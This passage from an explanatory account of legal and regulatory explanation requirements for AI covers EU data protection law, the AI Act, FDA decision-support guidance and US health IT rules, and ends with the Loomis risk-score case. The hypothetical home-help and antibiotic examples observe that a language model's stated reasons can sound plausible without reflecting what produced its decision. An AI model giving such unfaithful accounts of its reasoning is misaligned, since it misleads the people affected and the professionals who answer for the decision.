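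In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that the program's recommendations came from its training by doctors at Sloan Kettering, who had taught it how they would treat particular kinds of patient. The program then searched the published literature for studies to support its recommendation. A doctor could read those studies and judge whether they applied to her patient, but she could not tell from them why the program had ranked one treatment above another, or that the ranking reflected the preferences of one American hospital.

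Hospitals elsewhere differed in how often their doctors agreed with the program. At Manipal Hospitals in India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that its advice agreed with the decisions of the hospital's own cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Ross and Swetlitz reported that a Danish hospital had dropped the program after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. Both figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the program or the doctors were right. But a list of studies supporting the program's advice would have looked equally authoritative at both hospitals.

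In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz reported on internal IBM documents that criticised the program's training on a small number of hypothetical patients devised by doctors. In one example, the program recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Sloan Kettering replied that this was a test case and not a real patient. A doctor who read the cited studies and looked up the drug's warnings might have caught that error, but she would have needed documentation of the training to learn how few cases the advice was based on. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

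### Automated decisions in European data protection law

In the United States, lawmakers and courts dealt with explanation one field at a time. In 2016, Congress exempted some software from device regulation, on the condition, among others, that clinicians could review the basis for its recommendations. By then, defendants were already challenging risk scores in court. European law focused on the person affected by a decision, whatever the field. A 1978 French law gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

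The European Community's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread a version of this right to every member state. People could refuse to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated evaluation of, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. They could also ask for "knowledge of the logic involved". National courts rarely considered this provision and interpreted it narrowly when they did. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, could keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights it gave to different facts.

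The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which legislators adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive with rules that bind organisations directly. Four of its articles and one paragraph of its preamble matter here:

- Articles 13 and 14 concern what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data from them or obtains the data elsewhere. This includes the existence of automated decision-making and "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.
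- Article 15 gives people access to the same information on request.
- Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.
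- Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds one that Article 22 lacks, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 article that this right does not exist in the GDPR.

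Their argument began with the drafting history. The European Parliament had proposed listing an explanation of the decision among the safeguards in the binding text. The final version left it out of Article 22 and kept it only in Recital 71, which they took to be deliberate. They also argued that "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general, because organisations must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. On this reading, a refused borrower could learn what kinds of facts the lender's system considers but not why it refused her.

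Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to someone, for some purpose. In their reading, it has to be meaningful to the person the data concern, so that she can use her other rights. She can hardly contest a decision without knowing its grounds. They also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out why it gave its result. That is true of the scorecard above, since an applicant with the full table of points could calculate her own score, but it is far less true of a language model.

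Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that both camps expected too much of the right. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that explanations put the burden of policing a system on individuals who lack the time and expertise for it. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed a form of explanation that would be useful whether or not the law required one. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome, such as how much more a loan applicant would have needed to earn to be approved. An organisation can provide one without revealing how its model works.

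Military needs also prompted research on explanation. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 because soldiers and intelligence analysts would have to act on the output of neural networks. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams. It aimed to help users understand and appropriately trust a system while keeping accuracy high. Some teams trained networks to represent features that people can name, some built models with a more readable structure, and some fitted simple models to the behaviour of complicated ones. They worked mostly on tasks such as classifying images and controlling simulated vehicles, and the programme ended before language models came into wide use in offices and clinics.

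### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of the legal dispute in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what she already had.

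The company lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that this did not allow her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then noticed that the information she had received implied a very good credit standing, although she had been refused a €10 contract because of her actual profile.

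An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that CK receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

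The judges compared the law's language versions, where "meaningful" can suggest useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and held that these meanings complement one another. They gave most weight to the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let a person express her view and contest the decision. She cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. Reading Article 15 with Recital 71, the judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Selbst and Powles had defended the same conclusion, although Wachter and her colleagues were correct that Article 22 itself contains no such right.

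The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the company used. It must also be concise and intelligible. The court thus required an explanation that is both faithful and possible for a layperson to follow. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. In CK's case, the company has to explain how it reached the result of the actual profiling, and why that result differed from what it told her.

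For profiling of this kind, the Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed, and it can show a person what would have changed the decision, which a reason code doesn't. For the applicant in the table, the leading reason by one accepted benchmark was her use of her card limits. That reason was accurate, but if she had acted on it alone, even earning the full 70 points for that factor, she would have scored 190 and been refused again. With everything else in her original application unchanged, a credit history long enough to earn 65 points would have raised her score to 195, enough to pass.

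A company that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that a member state cannot decide the outcome of this balancing in advance, which leaves little room for the blanket protection that the German court gave SCHUFA's formula in 2014.

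### Applying the judgment to a drafted decision

Suppose a city council uses a language model to handle applications for help at home. The model reads each application and the attached medical notes, decides whether the applicant qualifies and drafts a letter, which an official signs. An elderly man receives a refusal stating that he can manage most daily tasks. He asks how the council reached its decision.

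The right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Here an official signed the letter, but the rule may still apply. In 2023 the Court of Justice decided in a case about SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, a third party "draws strongly" on the score when dealing with the person. A draft letter is a different kind of output from the probability in that case, but an official who signs nearly every draft unchanged is relying on the model at least as heavily as a lender relies on a score. If she rereads the file and often reaches a different conclusion, the decision is probably hers, and Article 22 does not apply. If the article does apply, the council would also need the man's explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, to base the decision on his health data.

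If the right applies, the council can fairly easily tell him which data it used, provided that it kept the prompt and the documents the model received. It cannot answer by handing over the model's billions of numbers, for the same reason that a formula was not enough for CK. The council must explain what was "actually applied", so the letter itself, or a longer set of reasons that the model writes on request, may not be enough either. Both are concise and easy to read, but the council has no assurance that the generated reasons describe how the model reached the refusal. If they don't, the man, like CK, has an explanation that doesn't match the actual decision.

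The council could instead vary the data. Suppose it runs the original file through the same version of the model 20 times and gets 19 refusals. It then removes a line in the notes saying that the man's daughter lives nearby, and another 20 runs give 5 refusals. When it instead removes an unrelated sentence of similar length, it still gets 19. This is good evidence that the line about his daughter affected the decision, though the letter never mentioned it. If the eligibility rules do not allow officials to consider relatives, the man has strong grounds to contest the refusal.

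A test like this has limits that a scorecard does not. The council could change a page of free text in more ways than it could ever test, and two facts may matter only in combination. The test is also worthless if the supplier has updated the model since the refusal and the old version is gone. And showing that a fact had an influence provides only part of the "procedure and principles" that the judgment requires. The council could avoid much of the difficulty by using the model only to extract facts from the file. An official would check those facts, and ordinary software would then apply the written eligibility rules to them. The rules would be the principles actually applied, although someone would still have to explain any fact that the model had extracted wrongly.

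### Transparency and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must design the system so that the deployer (the organisation that uses it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. The instructions need to include information for explaining or interpreting the output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require an account of the internal mechanism.

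Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies when a human made the decision on the system's advice. It covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A deployer could arguably comply by giving the decision-maker's own reasons and describing what the model contributed, without explaining how the model worked.

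AI systems in health and justice can be high-risk by two routes. The first is product law, which covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The second is Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare; systems that price life and health insurance; and systems that rank emergency calls or triage emergency patients. It also includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

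The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. Only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs, for example, only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. If several components together influence a decision, the Commission would assess the whole combination, including linked AI agents. The home-help system would therefore be high-risk even though an official signs each letter. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes tools for lawyers because lawyers do not act "on behalf of a judicial authority". The guidelines are not binding. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected the final version by the end of the year.

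These rules treat the doctor and the lawyer at the start of this account differently. An assistant that recommends antibiotics for a particular patient will usually be a medical device that needs independent assessment, so its provider must give the hospital the information required by Article 13. The patient will have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article excludes systems that are high-risk only through product law. Neither article covers the lawyer's drafting tool, but a similar tool would be high-risk if a judge used it to research the same case.

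### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Because the standards were late, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law.

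The Omnibus neither reworded nor postponed Article 86. The new dates apply only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies for similar reasons not to assume a blanket extension. But Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The Act will also generally not apply to high-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A person refused help by an older system may have to rely on the GDPR for years, and a separate bill to change the GDPR was still before Parliament when Kowalski wrote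 in August.

The Act's Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and only products in Section A, which include medical devices, have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to move the Section A laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The final regulation moved only machinery, so medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) called this "not the outcome" the industry body had sought, because it wanted manufacturers to deal with a single set of device rules.

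Devices therefore stay under the AI Act, but the Omnibus added a way to reduce the Act's requirements for them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include the transparency duty in Article 13, because existing product law gives equivalent or better protection. The European Parliament and Council allow this only if the overall level of protection does not fall. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the medical device rules may bring a larger change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would make those rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

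## Why clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation

MYCIN's builders wanted their program to explain itself partly because doctors are responsible for what they do to patients. Writers on medical AI have repeated that argument ever since, usually in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The clinician answers for the decision about the patient.
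2. Nobody can answer for following advice if they cannot assess its basis.
3. The basis of a system's advice must therefore be open to the clinician's review.

The argument for reviewable advice also assumes that doctors will keep using AI systems and remain responsible for the results. If nobody can assess an AI assistant's advice, the hospital could instead stop using it, or someone else, such as the company that sells it, could take responsibility for its mistakes.

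### Who answers for a treatment decision

An American patient harmed by the wrong antibiotic can sue the doctor for malpractice. She has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. A computer's recommendation does not excuse the doctor, although it may be evidence of what was reasonable. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI system's recommendation should be ready to explain why.

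The doctor on duty uses an AI assistant that her hospital chose. The hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own carelessness in selecting equipment, and the developer may be liable for a defective product. The doctor therefore shares responsibility with others, who need different information. Sources and reasons are most useful to the doctor, who has to judge one recommendation about one patient. The hospital needs documentation to judge whether the assistant is good enough to buy and keep.

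### Laboratory tests, drugs and specialists

Doctors already rely on treatments and tests they cannot explain. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Few doctors could describe how a laboratory analyser counts white cells, but nobody thinks them irresponsible for trusting the result.

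London's examples show that a doctor can answer for a decision without knowing the mechanism behind it. She can cite trials that measured what the drug does for patients like hers, and at what dose. She can also point out that the laboratory checks its analyser against known samples and is accountable if it fails to. The second premise is compatible with these examples if "basis" includes good evidence that advice of this kind is usually right for patients of this kind. If "basis" means only the reasoning behind a particular answer, the premise is false, because doctors routinely answer for decisions without knowing that reasoning.

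A language model might earn trust in the same way on a narrow task. But even with a very accurate assistant, unlike with a blood count, the doctor needs to know which facts about the patient it has already taken into account. Suppose the assistant estimates a 20% chance that the bacteria resist ceftriaxone, and the doctor knows that her patient spent a week in hospital last month, which triples the odds of resistance. If the assistant did not take the stay into account, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the chance to about 43%, so she might well choose another drug. If it did, the right figure is still 20%, and raising it would count the stay twice.

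A clinician can combine an AI assistant's advice with what she knows only if she can tell which facts the advice already reflects. She can do this with a white cell count, because the analyser measured only a blood sample. The assistant's average accuracy, however high, does not show her which facts its advice reflects.

Doctors also defer to specialists whose reasoning they could not reproduce, but a specialist holds a licence and is accountable for her advice. A language model cannot lose a licence or pay damages. If its developer accepted the same responsibility as a specialist, the doctor would have less need to assess the model's advice, and the case for making that advice reviewable would be weaker.

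### What informed consent requires

Before treating a patient, a doctor must tell her enough to let her make her own choice. Many American courts follow *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision in Washington, D.C., and ask what a reasonable patient would want to know. Others ask what doctors customarily disclose. The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Under either approach, the doctor mainly has to explain the proposed treatment, its important risks and the reasonable alternatives.

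The doctor should therefore tell the woman with the kidney infection that ceftriaxone is related to penicillin, that a reaction is possible but unlikely after a mild childhood rash, and that other antibiotics exist. The doctor can do so without knowing how the assistant produced its recommendation, and may not have to mention the assistant. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that American consent law generally does not require doctors to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation, although he identified possible exceptions.

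Consent depends on the basis of the advice when a ranking of treatments contains a value judgement. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall used Watson for Oncology to illustrate this in 2019. Ranking cancer treatments by how long patients survive gives survival priority over other goals, such as avoiding severe side effects, and a patient may disagree. The doctor can raise this with the patient only if the doctor knows what the ranking measures, which a sentence of documentation would explain.

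Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have broader access to information so that they could contest an AI diagnosis. This information would cover the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the system and the professionals. It would not explain the system's internal mechanism either. Consent is therefore a weaker reason than professional responsibility to demand such an explanation, but a stronger reason to tell doctors what a system is designed to achieve.

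### How Congress adopted the argument

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as records and guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth criterion puts the responsibility argument into law by requiring that the developer intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

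The Act does not ban opaque software, but a program that fails the fourth criterion remains a device, and its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. Congress in effect let developers choose between having the doctor review the basis for a recommendation and having a regulator examine the evidence. The choice fits better with the broader reading of "basis", which accepts tests and drugs, than with the strict one.

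The criterion also concerns the developer's intent, so software stays exempt even if a doctor never opens the supporting material. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a program that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient is still a device.

### The fourth criterion in the 2026 guidance

The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the statute in other ways. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers disclose the following. The middle column applies the list to the antibiotic assistant.

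| What the FDA recommends | What the assistant could show | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | For hospital doctors treating stable adults with a suspected kidney infection | Documentation |
| Required inputs, their relevance and quality | Allergies, recent hospital stays, earlier antibiotics, and where each fact should come from | Documentation |
| How the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language | The patients in the test data, and results for those with a penicillin allergy | Documentation |
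| The underlying sources | The treatment guideline, with its date | Cited sources |
| How the logic applied to this patient, and what is missing or unexpected | The rash set against the guideline's rule on allergies, and a warning that there is no culture result | Stated reasons |

The FDA expects this information even when a program is complex or its workings are a trade secret. The agency also warns against overloading the doctor, and suggests presenting the most relevant information first, followed by the details. It adds that in some cases a developer may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation.

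The FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also considers how far the software automates the decision. It gives automation bias as the reason for both. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may be exempt from regulation as a device, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is regulated as one.

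This exclusion predates the 2026 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA used to base it on the third criterion, about recommendations, and has now moved it to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version still referred to the exclusion under the third criterion, and the 29 January version deleted that reference. Covington adds that the FDA has never settled which decisions count as time-critical.

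In two of the FDA's examples, software fails this requirement even though the decision is not urgent. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly labelled its purpose, users and outputs, but the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of studies. It identifies its inputs, but it fails because it neither supplies the full studies nor points out which best match the patient.

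### Applying the criterion to the antibiotic assistant

Suppose the assistant's language model reads the woman's notes and writes "ceftriaxone", followed by its reasons. This output could fail the third criterion before the fourth is even considered, because the FDA generally treats a single specific recommendation as a directive. The FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, and its own example of a program that recommends an antibiotic falls under that exception. This patient probably has several reasonable options, so the developer would be safer presenting a list.

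The assistant could meet much of the fourth criterion. The developer can describe its tests, and the program can display the guideline and the documents it read. Describing the training data is harder if another company trained the underlying model. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. A displayed guideline is such a source, but it was not the basis of the recommendation if the model actually drew on text from its training. Watson for Oncology had a similar flaw, because it looked for supporting studies after its training had determined the advice.

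The mammogram example poses the most difficulty for language models. The FDA faults that program for giving no information about the variables that influenced its output. It does not ask for an account of the internal mechanism, which a doctor could not use at the bedside, but which variables influenced the output depends on that mechanism. A language model can readily list such variables, but the list may be plausible without reflecting what actually influenced the output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more of a "black box" their software is to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

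A different design avoids most of this. The model only extracts facts from the notes, such as "rash after penicillin, childhood", and links each one to its source passage. Ordinary software then compares those facts with the guideline's criteria and lists the drugs that the guideline allows. The FDA gives a similar program for kidney failure as an example of exempt software. That program shows how the patient's details match the guideline and flags any that are missing. The doctor can follow every step from fact to drug, but she would still have to search the file herself to discover that the model had missed an older letter about a severe reaction.

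The assistant might still not qualify for the exemption, because some of the cases it handles could be urgent. A 70-year-old with a fever and an infected kidney may be developing sepsis, in which delaying antibiotics can be fatal, and the FDA treats software that raises a sepsis alarm as a device. Under the guidance, the exemption depends on the software's intended use, so the developer could market the assistant for stable patients only, though doctors would presumably use it for other patients too.

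### The model cards of HTI-1

The Cures Act criterion sets out what a developer must do to stay outside device regulation. A second federal rule required documentation for AI tools inside electronic health records, whether or not they were devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The department said certified products supported care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

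From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance, and monitoring plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, publish a summary of how they did so, and keep all of this up to date. The rule's definition of a predictive tool included language models that make recommendations. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of the certified software, so an assistant that the hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

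All 31 attributes were documentation, so they could not have told the doctor why the assistant recommended ceftriaxone to this patient.

### Why HTI-5 removed them

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The office finalised the removal on 26 October 2026 in a rule known as HTI-5. The duty remains in force until the rule takes effect, which the GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, says is 28 December 2026.

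The general aims of ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), are to reduce the burden on developers, give them and healthcare providers more flexibility, and support innovation. ONC expects developers to have more time for what providers specifically need. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons specific to model cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The department's estimated savings of $1.55 billion cover all of HTI-5, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so the cost of the cards can't be inferred from that figure.

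A large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer to the finding that few clinicians opened the cards, because hospitals are responsible for the tools they choose and need documentation to choose them. It does not prove that hospital committees actually used the cards.

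ONC accepted a similar argument about privacy and security. It had also proposed to drop all 13 criteria in that area, but commenters objected that providers would then have to verify the features themselves and that developers might remove them to save money. According to the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to negotiate contracts. ONC kept those criteria. It dropped the cards because it had seen no benefit that justified the cost and because the requirement affected relatively few developers. But the commenters' argument applies to the cards too, since a small hospital is no more able to investigate a model's training data than to audit its encryption.

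Relying on the FDA for algorithm safety also has a limit, because its device rules don't cover software that meets the Cures Act criteria. Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many tools the only remaining federal minimum is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals, not developers, to look for tools that use factors such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This is slightly overstated, because a developer who wants the Cures Act exemption must still make the basis of its recommendations reviewable, and the FDA's list overlaps heavily with the 31 attributes. But developers generally decide for themselves whether they qualify, and the FDA's list is only a recommendation.

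Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and a large hospital group can probably insist on it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to ask for it again with every model update.

### State laws on disclosure and human review

Several states have passed laws of their own. Most of them require someone to tell the patient about the AI or to review its output:

- **Texas:** Since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI to help with diagnosis or treatment must review the records it creates and tell the patient about its use. A broader law in force since January 2026 also requires providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care, with extra time in emergencies.
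- **California:** Since January 2025, clinics must label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written and explain how to reach a human. They need no label if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Another law reserves decisions to refuse insurance cover on medical grounds for licensed professionals.
- **Illinois:** Since August 2025, therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans without their review and approval.

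Human review can change many outcomes. Medicare has been testing the use of AI to decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have correctly referred some of those requests for human review, so the figures do not measure its error rate.

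None of these state laws requires the reviewer to know why the system produced its output. In Texas, the woman with the kidney infection would learn that her doctor had used an AI assistant, but neither Texas law would give her the right to learn why it recommended ceftriaxone.

### Whether doctors or developers should be liable

The responsibility argument assumes that doctors will remain accountable for AI advice, which was still in dispute in 2026. The American Medical Association wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for their systems' failures and misdiagnoses. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be liable when they require doctors to use a system and so prevent them from reducing its risks.

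Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from most civil claims over errors their tools make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them for clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications, and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings.

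Supporters of developer liability argue that the developer knows most about the system and can correct an error for every patient at once. Those who would leave liability with doctors argue that doctors see the patient and can stop bad advice before it does harm, and that fear of lawsuits may keep useful tools off the market. Which argument is more persuasive depends on the error. If the assistant recommends ceftriaxone and displays a letter recording a severe reaction to penicillin, the doctor should notice. If an update has stopped the model from reading scanned letters and the screen shows no sign of it, only the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

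Existing law may also discourage doctors from using their own judgement. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that doctors are safest when they follow the standard of care, whatever the AI recommends, which gives them a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. In a 2021 experiment on how jurors might judge such decisions, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four accounts of a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either standard or unusual treatment. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it gave the doctor no comparable protection. The cases were hypothetical, and real juries hear experts and arguments, but the results suggest that a doctor who overrules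 an AI system may also have to justify that decision.

Under the RISE Act, doctors would bear more of the liability for mistakes, so the quality of the available explanation would matter more to them. A doctor responsible for a prescription might learn from a model card that the assistant does badly with penicillin allergies, but she could not learn from it whether the assistant had missed the letter in this patient's file.

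## Why courts and lawyers need reasons they can check and contest

A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic will often find out within days because the fever doesn't come down, but a judge who misreads a statute gets no such signal. Nobody can measure whether the deadline for the coma patient's lawsuit stopped running while the patient was unconscious. The answer depends on what the statute and earlier decisions allow, and a judge shows that her answer is right by giving reasons for it.

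London's point about aspirin therefore carries less weight in law. Good results can justify using a drug that nobody understands, but most legal decisions produce no result that would show whether they were right. Predictions, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime, can be checked later, but a court must still decide how much they should count.

A judgment's grounds also matter after the case is over. The losing party appeals by showing that they are wrong in law or unsupported by the evidence, and later courts follow the grounds of a precedent. Lawyers mainly need sources they can open, because they have to verify what they file, while judges have to justify the outcome and need reasons they are willing to sign. The losing party needs to know what the decision actually rested on, in enough detail to show a mistake.

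The losing party's need is the starting point of the argument from contestability, which is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision on its grounds:

1. People are entitled to challenge official decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can do so effectively only if they know the grounds and can test them.
3. Officials must therefore give grounds that the affected person can test.

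Few people dispute the first premise. The second is harder because it is unclear how much a person must be able to test. Two American courts faced that question before lawyers had language models, and reached different conclusions.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider a risk score when neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the program calculated it. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores,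 the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program had weighed his history. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because he had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, so he could check, for example, whether he had 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

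Those opportunities only cover mistakes in the inputs, so they don't help a defendant who suspects that the program gives arrests too much weight or adds them up incorrectly. The secrecy also affected Loomis's argument about gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male against him, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. Neither side could settle the point, but the court upheld the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate.

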